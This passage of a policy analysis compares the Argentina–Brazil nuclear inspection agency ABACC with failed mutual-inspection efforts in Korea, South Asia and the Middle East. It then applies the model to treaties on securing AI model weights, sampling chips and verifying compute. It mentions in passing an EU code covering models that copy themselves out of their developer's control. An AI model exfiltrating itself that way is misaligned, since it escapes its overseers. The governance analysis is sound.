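A protocol for Argentina alone would first face a legal difficulty. Argentina and Brazil share one safeguards agreement, so Argentina would need either the other parties' cooperation or a separate text. Euratom's members avoided this problem by bringing their protocols into force on the same day in April 2004.

If Argentina found a way to adopt the Protocol without Brazil, the IAEA could begin evaluating Argentina's whole programme and might after some years give it the stronger conclusion. Brazil would stay in the weaker category. It could probably still use the suppliers' exception, because it would still belong to a regional arrangement, and it could block any attempt to remove the exception. But Brazil argues that peer inspection makes the Protocol unnecessary, and it would struggle to persuade anyone of this once Argentina, its only peer,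 had adopted the Protocol.

The IAEA would also learn more about Brazil, because Argentina would have to report its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, including any to Brazil. France's reporting duties similarly allowed the IAEA to ask about French help with the submarine. Brazil might respond by buying less from Argentina or sharing less with it.

ABACC could continue, since the Bilateral Agreement does not depend on the Protocol. The two countries would still have the same duties to each other, but their duties to the IAEA would differ. IAEA inspectors would visit places in Argentina that ABACC's Brazilian inspectors had no right to enter, so Brazil would know less about its neighbour than the IAEA did. Euratom has survived unequal duties, but it has many members and would outlast a rift between two of them. Because ABACC has only two members, a rift between them could end it.

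Brazil is less likely to move first, because it has more to hide and less interest in selling reactors. If Brazil did, Argentina would lose its main reason for holding out and would probably follow within a few years.

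## Why reciprocal inspection has rarely been copied

In more than thirty years, no other pair of countries has set up an agency like ABACC. North and South Korea came closest when they agreed to inspect each other the winter ABACC began, but they then spent a year arguing over what the inspectors would see. India and Pakistan tell each other where their nuclear sites are but don't inspect each other's sites. In the Middle East, the idea has hardly gone beyond workshops. Luers reports that some experts doubt other regions could copy the institution, though those regions might borrow techniques such as remote monitoring.

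### Korea and the price of a visit

In 1991 each Korea had a specific reason to suspect the other. The United States had long kept nuclear weapons in the South, and the North was building a plant at Yongbyon that could separate plutonium. That autumn President George H. W. Bush began withdrawing American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and on 18 December South Korean President Roh Tae-woo announced that none remained in his country.

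The South had just proposed a trial in which it would open Kunsan air base and one civilian nuclear site if the North opened Sunchon air base and Yongbyon. The North put off an answer, but on 26 December it unexpectedly dropped its own draft treaty and adopted much of the South's. Five days later the two sides agreed on a joint declaration, which came into force in February 1992. They gave up nuclear weapons and also enrichment and reprocessing, which Argentina and Brazil had kept.

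Under the declaration, each side would choose places to inspect on the other's territory, but the other side could veto any visit. The two governments left the details to a Joint Nuclear Control Commission, which first met on 19 March.

South Korea proposed that each side could visit 56 places a year, 20 of them military bases, according to *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (Cheon 2015, written in 1994). Some visits would be "special inspections", with 24 hours' notice and no right of refusal. A chronology in NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization* gives the same total but divides it into 16 regular inspections of nuclear sites and 40 special inspections of military bases. North Korea objected that inspections without a right of refusal violated the declaration. It was right about the wording, but a veto would have let either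 side keep inspectors out of the site that worried the other.

North Korea offered to open only Yongbyon, and in return it wanted to inspect every American base in South Korea. It argued that the two sides had to remove each other's suspicions at the same time, and it was suspicious of all the bases. The South wanted each side to open an equal number of sites of the same kind. It had opened its nuclear sites to the IAEA in 1975, and it thought such sites were a poor exchange for military bases that no outsider had seen.

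According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Koreas Move Toward Accord to Bar A-Arms*, the Bush administration had quietly decided in December to let North Korean officials into American bases. In June 1992 the South said the North might inspect those bases if the North opened its own, but the two sides could not agree on what a fair exchange was. Argentina and Brazil had an easier time because each had a secret enrichment plant and could offer a visit to it in exchange for a visit to the other's.

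The IAEA's presence also weakened the case for mutual inspection. North Korea signed a full safeguards agreement in January 1992, and by June it claimed that the IAEA's visits had removed all suspicion. After one failed meeting, held as an IAEA team arrived in the North, a South Korean official complained that the North "just would not budge", according to a Reuters report in The Independent. Argentina and Brazil had needed their own inspections because they rejected the NPT, whereas both Koreas belonged to it. Cheon later counted the Koreas' membership as an advantage for a Korean version of ABACC, but in 1992 it gave the North an argument for keeping South Korean inspectors out.

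South Korea and the United States had cancelled their annual military exercise, Team Spirit, for 1992 but planned to hold it again in 1993 unless the talks made progress. The talks broke down because the North wanted the 1993 exercise cancelled before any inspection, while the South wanted at least one inspection first. The two sides reached deadlock at the commission's eleventh meeting, on 27 November 1992. At the thirteenth and last, on 25 January 1993, the North refused to negotiate about anything until the exercise was cancelled. In March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Neither side ever carried out an inspection under the declaration.

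### Plans for a Korean ABACC

Cheon, a researcher at a South Korean institute for the study of unification, blamed the failure of reciprocal inspection between the two Koreas on their lack of trust in each other, the North's resistance to openness of any kind, and both sides' limited ability to monitor each other from a distance, which made everything depend on sending in inspectors. In *Applying ABACC Experiences to the Korean Peninsula*, a workshop talk from about 2001, he also argued that the Koreas should have begun building confidence before starting with inspections.

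He proposed that the two Koreas begin with modest confidence-building and then negotiate mutual inspections of nuclear sites, excluding military bases. They would later found a joint agency and finally bring in the IAEA. The joint agency would have been stronger than ABACC, because it could have ordered special inspections on its own authority and would have controlled all nuclear material and equipment that either Korea made or traded.

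Others at the workshop were sceptical. One doubted that not knowing the procedure was the obstacle to inspections. He thought lessons from South America would not help if North Korea did not want inspections, and added that neither Argentina nor Brazil had feared war or ceasing to exist as a state. Another participant questioned Cheon's order of events. He thought that preparing for inspections itself builds confidence, because governments have to exchange lists of plants and material and make preliminary visits.

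The presidents of Argentina and Brazil toured each other's plants before there were any inspectors, which supports Cheon, but the two countries exchanged full lists only as part of setting up the inspections. The objection about the wedding is still hard to answer, because better procedures would not have given North Korea a reason to want inspectors.

The idea returned after the leaders of the two Koreas met in April 2018. In *Nuclear Diplomacy Between Brazil and Argentina*, Kutchesfahani (2018) recommended regular talks and reciprocal visits on the South American model. She conceded that North Korea had a nuclear weapons programme and that the South had American nuclear protection, while Argentina and Brazil had neither. The North's weapons programme changes the inspectors' task, because they would have to find out how much nuclear material had already gone into weapons. In December 2018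 soldiers from each Korea crossed the border to check that the other had dismantled some of its guard posts, but no nuclear inspections followed.

### Lists without inspectors in India and Pakistan

Like Argentina and Brazil, India and Pakistan considered the NPT discriminatory, and neither India nor Pakistan joined it. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, writes that Pakistan wanted a bilateral or regional arrangement instead and long proposed mutual inspection. Its military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, proposed it publicly in the early 1980s, according to Neo Network's *Documents reveal how India tracked Pakistan's nuclear device*.

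India preferred to discuss global disarmament. It also worried about China, and a bargain with Pakistan alone would have restricted India but not China. In 1979 the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, refused any formal nuclear agreement with Pakistan. He told the Americans that if Pakistan exploded a bomb he would act to "smash it", according to a declassified memo that Rediff (2010) reported. The National Security Archive records that American officials tried that spring to arrange "mutual restraint" between the two countries, and failed.

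In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building. Pakistan soon received intelligence reports that India might bomb its enrichment plant. Mehmood recounts that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart at a 1983 IAEA meeting in Vienna that Pakistan would answer such a raid by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 Zia and India's new prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their governments signed a treaty making the same promise on 31 December 1988.

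The treaty between India and Pakistan has only three articles. Neither country may attack the other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January each gives the other the latitude and longitude of its own. During the negotiations, Pakistan asked for a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement. India called the clause redundant and feared that Pakistan would use it to introduce mutual inspection. Pakistan denied this intention and eventually gave up the clause.

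India and Pakistan have kept exchanging their lists of nuclear installations, and did so for the 35th time in January 2026, less than eight months after four days of fighting between them, according to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations*. But the lists are secret, and the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* points out that the treaty doesn't provide for verification, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete. A government that leaves a secret plant off its list loses little except a clear claim to the treaty's protection for that plant.

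Some critics think even the coordinates could help an enemy plan a surprise attack. Mehmood disagrees, and the coordinates probably add little to what satellite pictures already show. An inspector would learn much more, such as which building holds the plutonium and when it moves. Two countries that have threatened to bomb each other's nuclear sites have reason to keep that information secret. The treaty has probably lasted partly because it requires them to disclose so little.

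Pakistan tried again in 1991, proposing a conference with India, China, the Soviet Union and the United States at which India and Pakistan would give up nuclear weapons and accept verification. India rejected the plan. Both countries tested weapons in 1998, and Mehmood cites estimates of about 170 warheads each. Full mutual inspection would now reveal the size of those arsenals, while inspections that excluded military plants would miss the most important nuclear material.

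### Israeli interest in ABACC

In 1974, Iran and Egypt proposed at the United Nations that the Middle East become a zone free of nuclear weapons, but the region still has no inspectorate of its own. Officials in the region have studied ABACC. At the workshop where Cheon spoke, an unnamed participant described a series of meetings on ABACC in the Middle East and said Israel had been the most interested country. According to the participant, officials at Israel's defence ministry and atomic energy commission found the IAEA's approach unacceptable. They would not have believed the IAEA if it had cleared Iran, and they wanted Israelis among the inspectors. They would also have liked Arab states to become democracies first, which the participant thought could take fifty years.

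One person's recollection is weak evidence of Israeli policy. But cross-inspection rests on the same reasoning, that a government is more willing to believe its own inspectors than an international body.

Israel would find it much harder to accept inspectors in return. Most analysts believe it has nuclear weapons, and it has never joined the NPT. In an agency like ABACC, it would have to admit Iranian or Arab inspectors to its reactor at Dimona. If it kept Dimona closed, its neighbours would be accepting Israeli inspectors on unequal terms, and Argentina and Brazil had objected to the NPT for being unequal. In an agency with more than two members, the others could also outvote Israel unless it had a veto.

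Countries in the region have also repeatedly attacked each other's nuclear sites. Mehmood's list includes an Iranian raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1980 and Israeli raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. If Iran let in Israeli inspectors, it would have good reason to suspect them of choosing targets.

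### Five conditions

Argentina and Brazil had five advantages in 1991, and each of the other cases lacked several of them:

| Condition | Argentina and Brazil | The Koreas | India and Pakistan | Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar capabilities | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| No existing arsenal | Yes | In doubt in 1992, no today | No | No, because of Israel |
| No fear that inspection data will guide an attack | Largely | Probably not | No | No |
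| Political leaders control the military's sites | Mostly | Partly | Weakly in Pakistan | Varies |
| Something to gain from outsiders | Yes | Yes | Some | Unclear |

Some of these entries are judgements. For example, the Koreas had only an armistice, so a commander who opened an air base at a day's notice would probably have expected the inspectors to report what they saw to their own air force. This fear is inferred from the situation, because the North's recorded objections were about fairness and the wording of the declaration.

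A leader's control over the military matters because the most sensitive plants often belong to the armed forces. Brazil's civilian presidents could get the navy to open Aramar. South Korea's Roh Tae-woo could not open American bases without Washington's consent. Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister when it signed the 1988 treaty, had little say over a nuclear programme that the army dominated. But North Korea's Kim Il-sung had complete control of his army and still kept inspectors out, so control helps only if the leader wants inspections.

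Rewards from outsiders were not enough either. North Korea wanted better relations with the United States and Japan but still refused reciprocal inspection. India and Pakistan got some of these rewards without inspections. Mehmood credits their treaty with helping both avoid American sanctions and keep American aid through 1989.

One success and a few failures cannot show which of the five conditions was decisive. The failed cases lacked several at once, and countries that had or wanted nuclear weapons usually also feared attack, so the effects of these two factors are hard to separate. The conditions were also drawn from Argentina and Brazil, the one pair that succeeded, so that pair was bound to meet them. Other features the two countries shared would fit as well, such as having closely related languages or being outside the NPT. The comparison can rule out a few simple explanations. For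 example, resentment of an unequal treaty cannot be enough to produce mutual inspection, because India and Pakistan shared that resentment.

The superpowers' experience suggests that some of the conditions are not strictly necessary. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, although both countries had huge arsenals and feared attack. Cheon notes that they reached this point only after years of hotlines, notifications and data exchanges. Their task was also narrower than ABACC's, since they had to check the removal of certain missiles, not account for all nuclear material. And each side had so many other weapons, many on submarines, that nothing an inspector saw at those bases could have made a first strike safe. Pakistan in the 1980s, by contrast, had one main enrichment plant, and an Indian raid on it could have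 destroyed much of the country's nuclear programme. Rivals may therefore be able to inspect each other even when both are armed, as long as neither has to open a site it cannot risk losing.

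## What AI security agreements would ask of states

No treaty yet requires governments to protect AI models from theft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals for controlling AI as still conceptual or in early negotiation. But the European Union already requires companies to guard their most capable models, and researchers have written proposals detailed enough to show which countries would make the rules and which would only follow them.

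### What a stolen copy would undo

Developers train an advanced model by running thousands of specialised chips, often for months. This produces a file of weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the model without having to train it. An agreement that limits training can therefore fail if somebody steals an existing model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the most advanced AI work. It would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would leave groups of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, unmonitored, because training a model up to that limit on so few chips would take about two years. But running a finished model takes much less computation.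 Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A thief could therefore run a stolen model of that size on unmonitored chips, though slowly and for only a few users.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove a model's safeguards, which are often in the weights, and pass the unrestricted version on to others. A rival that stole a model could gain years of progress, and the country it stole from would have less reason to keep accepting limits.

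The owner of an AI model might not notice if someone copied its weights, because the originals would still be in place. There would be no gap in the accounts, as there is when uranium goes missing from a factory.

### The parts of a weight security obligation

Governments would have to agree on which models to cover, how well to protect them, who checks the protection, and what a country must do after a theft.

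Lawmakers usually decide which models to cover by counting the operations in their training. EU law presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class above 10²⁵ operations, while an American rule of January 2025 set the line at 10²⁶. Any fixed number loses its force as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computation each year. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only

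10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

Governments could lower the threshold to keep up. But the newly covered developers would have used about an eightieth of the computation and would have to provide the same protection, so security would take a much larger share of their budgets. Many of these developers would probably be in countries that started late.

For the standard of protection, most proposals can draw on a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. It grades security by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

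| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The scale describes results but not how to achieve them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into requirements for data centres. It draws on American government documents, including federal lists of security controls, the intelligence agencies' rules for secure buildings and a National Security Agency specification for shielded rooms. These are sensible sources of expertise, but a foreign government that adopted the standard would depend on texts that American agencies write and revise. RAND has also extended the five levels from weights to research insights, which are harder to contain because they are spread across documents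 and people's memories. An obligation that covered insights would restrict what scientists can publish, including scientists in the many countries that have no leading models.

Europe has gone furthest in checking AI developers' security. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them against unauthorised access, release and theft. An accompanying code of practice adds independent testing, simulated attacks and plans for responding to incidents, and it also covers models that copy themselves out of their developer's control. But the EU is supervising companies that want to sell in its market, whereas a treaty would require governments to let outsiders judge the security of their own countries' most valuable technology.

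A duty to report the theft of a model would be the hardest part to enforce, because the victim would have reasons to keep quiet. Reporting the theft would reveal that its security had failed and that a rival might now have its best model. Nobody can recall a copied file, so the main use of a report is to warn other countries what the stolen model can do.

### Who would decide, inspect and pay

The MIRI draft would set the same training limits for every country, but the United States and China would run the agreement. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, though they could admit others, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations, about a week of computing on 16 H100s, would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on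 site. Only the United States and China would be entitled to receive all the technical body's information.

Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The Council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory, but no other country could. The two could also amend the treaty for all members by agreeing with each other. Neither Argentina nor Brazil can change ABACC's basic rules without the other's ratification.

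Scher and colleagues concentrate power this way because no agreement would work without the two countries that lead in AI, neither trusts the other, and a small council can react quickly. They compare the Council with the IAEA's Board, but the likeness is slight. The Board has 35 members, of which 13 are countries advanced in nuclear technology and 22 are elected by all the member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

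Unlike the NPT, the draft treaty would also stop the leading countries from training any more models with over 10²⁴ operations. But countries could keep the models they already had, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. A country without one could not train its own, and Article XIII would give it no access to anyone else's unless the owner agreed, though it could still use models with published weights. Even so, the treaty would divide countries by which models they had when it took effect, much as the NPT divides them by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

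The Council's members would pay the regular budget, so at first the two countries in charge would also bear the cost. That would be generous, because inspectors would have to watch data centres all over the world. It would also leave other members with little influence over how the inspectorate spent its money.

The draft sets no standard for protecting model weights. The paper lists better security for AI projects among the steps governments could take now, but the treaty text commits the technical body only to "robust security practices". That body could demand copies of models from every monitored training run, including the final version, so without a strict standard it might become the best place to steal them.

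Another clause allows lighter physical inspection of data centres that matter for national security. Scher and colleagues concede that this could weaken the agreement if countries see it as unfair. Any country could use the clause, but those with the most military computing would benefit most.

Some of the inequality is easy to remove. *Article IV*, another version of the text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the inspectorate keep what it learns about declared training to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs every member.

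*An international project to develop AGI*, a paper from the research group Forethought, proposes that a group of countries build the most advanced AI together. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) This joint project would follow the example of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in the 1960s. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They could invite other countries to join with a lower status. Members would invest in the project in return for shares, and would ban any other frontier training on their territory. A member's votes would depend on the size of its investment.

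A country left out of the project would have a motive to steal its weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that non-members benefit from the arrangement, partly to discourage theft and espionage. This could work, but non-members would still have no vote on what they received.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's AI regulation. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. A certificate is fairer than a fixed list of countries, because a government can change its laws to earn one. But it would only give a country the right to buy chips. A country that passed every inspection could still be excluded from the joint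 project.

### The American rule of January 2025

The United States briefly adopted its own hierarchy in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips, or the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, anywhere in the world. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the rule did not restrict published weights, and it set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier places.

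Exceptions to the licence requirement divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could import chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. All other countries, including Argentina, Brazil and India, were in a middle group with national ceilings on chip imports. A data centre in the middle group could earn better terms by meeting security requirements, but only the US government could move a country from one group to another.

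The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department complained of the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to second-tier status.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the US government began in June 2026 to require a licence before foreigners could use certain models from an American company. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners and the company's own foreign employees from the requirement for the more specialised model. Users abroad regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter restrictions.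 A government that saw this would have good reason to want its own model, and each new national model adds another set of weights to guard.

### Objections on record and objections to expect

The clearest foreign objection to the 2025 rule came from Europe. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, and two senior members of the European Commission protested as soon as the rule appeared. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

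Brazil and India have complained in more general terms. President Lula told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was creating an oligopoly of knowledge, controlled by a few companies in even fewer countries. Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant giving everyone access to it, especially in the global South. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, both countries joined the other members in calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

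The UN has since given them a place to pursue this. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. Talks between Washington and Beijing may matter more. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that those talks cover shared technical dangers and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This might help the two rivals agree, but it would exclude the subjects that matter most to third countries, which do not take part in the talks.

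All these complaints are about access and who makes the rules, and none is an objection to a duty to guard weights. The claim that Brazil or India would condemn a weight security treaty as another NPT is therefore only a prediction, though history gives it some support. India has refused the NPT for more than half a century, and a Brazilian diplomat who read the MIRI draft would recognise the two-member Council and the cut-off date. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that the draft's first article follows the NPT's.

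There are also reasons to doubt the prediction. Joining the NPT meant giving up an option Brazil wanted to keep, whereas a duty to guard weights would require nothing of a country that has no covered models. Such a country might welcome the duty, since a criminal with a stolen model could attack it as easily as any other country. It would be more likely to object if the treaty also banned publishing weights, because free models are the cheapest way for a poorer country to catch up.

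### Should the leaders carry heavier duties?

An obligation to secure model weights could reverse the inequality of the NPT. The countries with the most capable models have the most to guard, so a rule based on the models would send most of the inspectors to those countries. ABACC already applies the same criteria to Brazil and Argentina, and its inspectors spend more days in Brazil as a result.

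Country lists are harder to defend, but they address a real danger. A government can send police to take model weights from even a well-secured building in its country, so an exporter has reason to consider who governs the country as well as how secure the building is. The exporter could still state its concerns as conditions that any country might meet, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in its 2011 exception.

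The same security requirements can be much harder for some states to meet than for others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep out determined states without government help. American and Chinese developers can get that help from some of the world's strongest security services. A Brazilian developer would have to rely on a much smaller one or accept foreign help, possibly from a country it wanted protection against. If a treaty let only developers at level 5 keep advanced models, perhaps only two or three countries could meet the requirement.

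Sharing the cost would be a better solution than lowering standards for poorer countries, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and would go after the one with the weakest protection. Wasil and colleagues found that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons attract members by helping them with peaceful uses of the technology. A weight security treaty could attract members by helping to pay for protection, although the richer members would then be helping possible competitors to keep advanced models.

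## Which parts of the model carry over to AI

ABACC did more to make inspection acceptable to Argentina and Brazil than to improve inspection methods. Its inspectors mostly use methods that the IAEA had already developed, and the two countries added an agreement to admit each other's inspectors. An agreement to secure model weights would need both effective methods and governments willing to accept inspection. A government might welcome inspectors from an equal partner and still have its model stolen, or it might know how to check a data centre and refuse to let anyone do it. Nobody appears to have published a plan for applying ABACC to model weights, so any comparison has to rest on the agency's practice and on research into verifying other kinds of AI agreement.

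### Equal votes over a moving standard

Equal governance is the easiest part to copy because it depends on a voting rule and needs no new technology. Two governments could appoint two commissioners each, staff a joint secretariat and draw up a shared list of inspectors. No such body for AI exists in 2026. The closest equivalent is a new dialogue between the United States and China, which has no staff or inspectors.

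Equal votes can make decisions too slow for AI security. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades, but a data centre that could keep out skilled hackers two years ago may be unable to do so now. An AI agreement could copy ABACC's split between treaty rules and working procedures. The treaty would set only the required result, for example that a developer must be able to stop criminal syndicates, and the commission would decide the methods.

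Each update would still need both governments' consent, and a country whose data centres would fail a stricter rule has a reason to delay it. The treaty could instead let the experts' revisions take effect every six months unless both governments objected. That would keep the rules current, but it would remove the veto that made ABACC acceptable.

AI researchers have given more thought than ABACC's founders did to what should happen between a suspicion and the end of the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), suggests escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting side first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site more closely, then demands more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, it could ask the other side to switch off some or all of its AI chips during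 the investigation. Two governments with equal votes could agree in advance that either may take the early steps alone. It is harder to let one side order a shutdown alone, because a shutdown would be very expensive and a rival might demand one just to gain time.

### Inspectors who could also be thieves

In the AI version of cross-inspection, engineers from one country would visit the other's data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors.

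Governments have little practice at this kind of inspection. The commentator tomsmilton claims in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, for safety testing. If so, a company will sometimes let an ally's experts examine a valuable model. But the United States got no matching right in return, and the British experts tested the model's safety without inspecting how well Anthropic guarded the weights.

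A deeper problem, with no parallel in the nuclear case, is that an inspector of AI security may work for the government most likely to steal the weights. An Argentine inspector in a Brazilian fuel factory and his government both want the uranium to stay where it is. To judge whether a data centre could resist a determined state, the AI inspector has to look for weaknesses that such a state could use. If he keeps some of them for his own intelligence service instead of reporting them, his hosts can't repair them.

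How readily two rivals would accept inspection of their AI security depends on the level of protection the agreement requires. Both lose if a criminal gang steals either one's model, so each has good reason to want the other's defences to work against gangs. At the top of RAND's five-level scale, where the attacker is a leading intelligence agency, each country would be helping to protect the other's models from its own spies. Inspection is therefore easiest to accept at a level of security that would not protect the most advanced models.

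There are also few people who could serve as inspectors. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought the United States had between 100 and 200 researchers in hardware security, counting graduate students, and only a handful of groups that were very good at attacking hardware. Another estimated that Europe had at least 200 serious researchers. These are two guesses about one speciality, but they suggest that most countries would struggle to fill a list like ABACC's, which has about 50 inspectors from each side. Many of the people who are qualified work for intelligence agencies or for competitors of the companies they would inspect.

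The host's own security team could carry out the test attack while the visitors chose the time and target and watched the result. The visitors would learn whether the attack had worked without learning every detail of how, but the host's team might not try very hard. The two countries could also buy the same servers that the data centre uses and test them in a shared laboratory. Both sides would learn of any flaw found there at the same time, so neither could keep it secret to use against the other. However, the tests would not reveal mistakes in how the data centre had set up its own equipment.

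### Counting chips

Nuclear accounting works because uranium is a physical substance that inspectors can weigh. Chips are the closest equivalent among the inputs to AI, whereas training data and algorithms fit on a disk. Baker and colleagues compare chips with data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water, and find chips the most suitable for accounting because they are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space.

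Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One of these tools is the list that a nuclear plant sends after its annual stocktaking, and its AI equivalent would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware. She rates this as hardly feasible at present, because no central body has the power to demand such inventories. Two governments could avoid this problem by setting up a joint agency, which would need authority in only two countries, though both would first have to pass laws requiring data centre owners to report.

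Suppose two such states each declare 20,000 AI chips and one protected model. The visiting inspectors choose chips at random from the host's list, find each one in its rack and test it with a cryptographic challenge that only the genuine chip can pass. The inspectors need to know how many chips they have to check.

Call the number of declared chips N, the number of missing ones d and the size of the sample n. The chance that a particular missing chip is outside the sample is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all of them are outside it is about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. The inspectors decide what chance of overlooking the loss they can accept, which safeguards experts call β, and solve for n:

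n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 200 chips are missing and the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of overlooking the loss,

n = 20,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/200)) ≈ 297

They therefore need to check about 300 chips, or 1.5 per cent of the total, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. The work grows quickly as the loss gets smaller:

| Chips missing out of 20,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
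|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 60 |
| 200 | about 300 |
| 16 | about 3,400 |
| 1 | 19,000 |

The two states would have to agree on how large a loss matters, as the IAEA did when it defined a significant quantity. Losing 200 chips would be serious. If 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, as the MIRI draft treaty assumes, 200 would need about two months. But the number of chips that matters keeps falling. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then two years from now 22 chips will be able to do what 200 can do today, and inspectors would have to check about 2,500 chips to be equally sure of noticing the loss.

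The inspectors take their sample from the host's own list, so they cannot discover a chip that the host never declared. ABACC has the same weakness with uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but located the buildings that housed only 15 per cent. It was looking for large, visible sites, and a government with spies and access to building permits could find more. Satellites reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible.

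New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. The United States could also keep better track of the chips it exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. All of these methods could be put into practice in about a year, and the US Commerce Department, the exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. Such checks would resemble the IAEA's older agreements, which covered a reactor bought from abroad but nothing the buyer had built at home. The United States would learn about its customers without revealing anything about itself to them.

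### Checking what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors find every chip in its rack, some chips may be doing forbidden work, because a training run does not change a chip's weight or composition. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking what the chips in a data centre do. Security features inside a chip could record its activity. Devices on the cables could copy the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Governments could also protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence services.

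Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work. The host would say that it had run a certain model on certain inputs, and the inspectors would rerun a random part of the job to see whether they got the same answer. An honest host can fail this test because computers round off numbers as they add, so the total can vary slightly with the order of the numbers, and chips do not always add in the same order. Baker and colleagues think that developers can solve this fairly easily, for instance by using whole numbers, which need no rounding when added. They also estimate that storing the inputs would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model. The host might object to keeping the inputs, though, because they may include medical records or state secrets.

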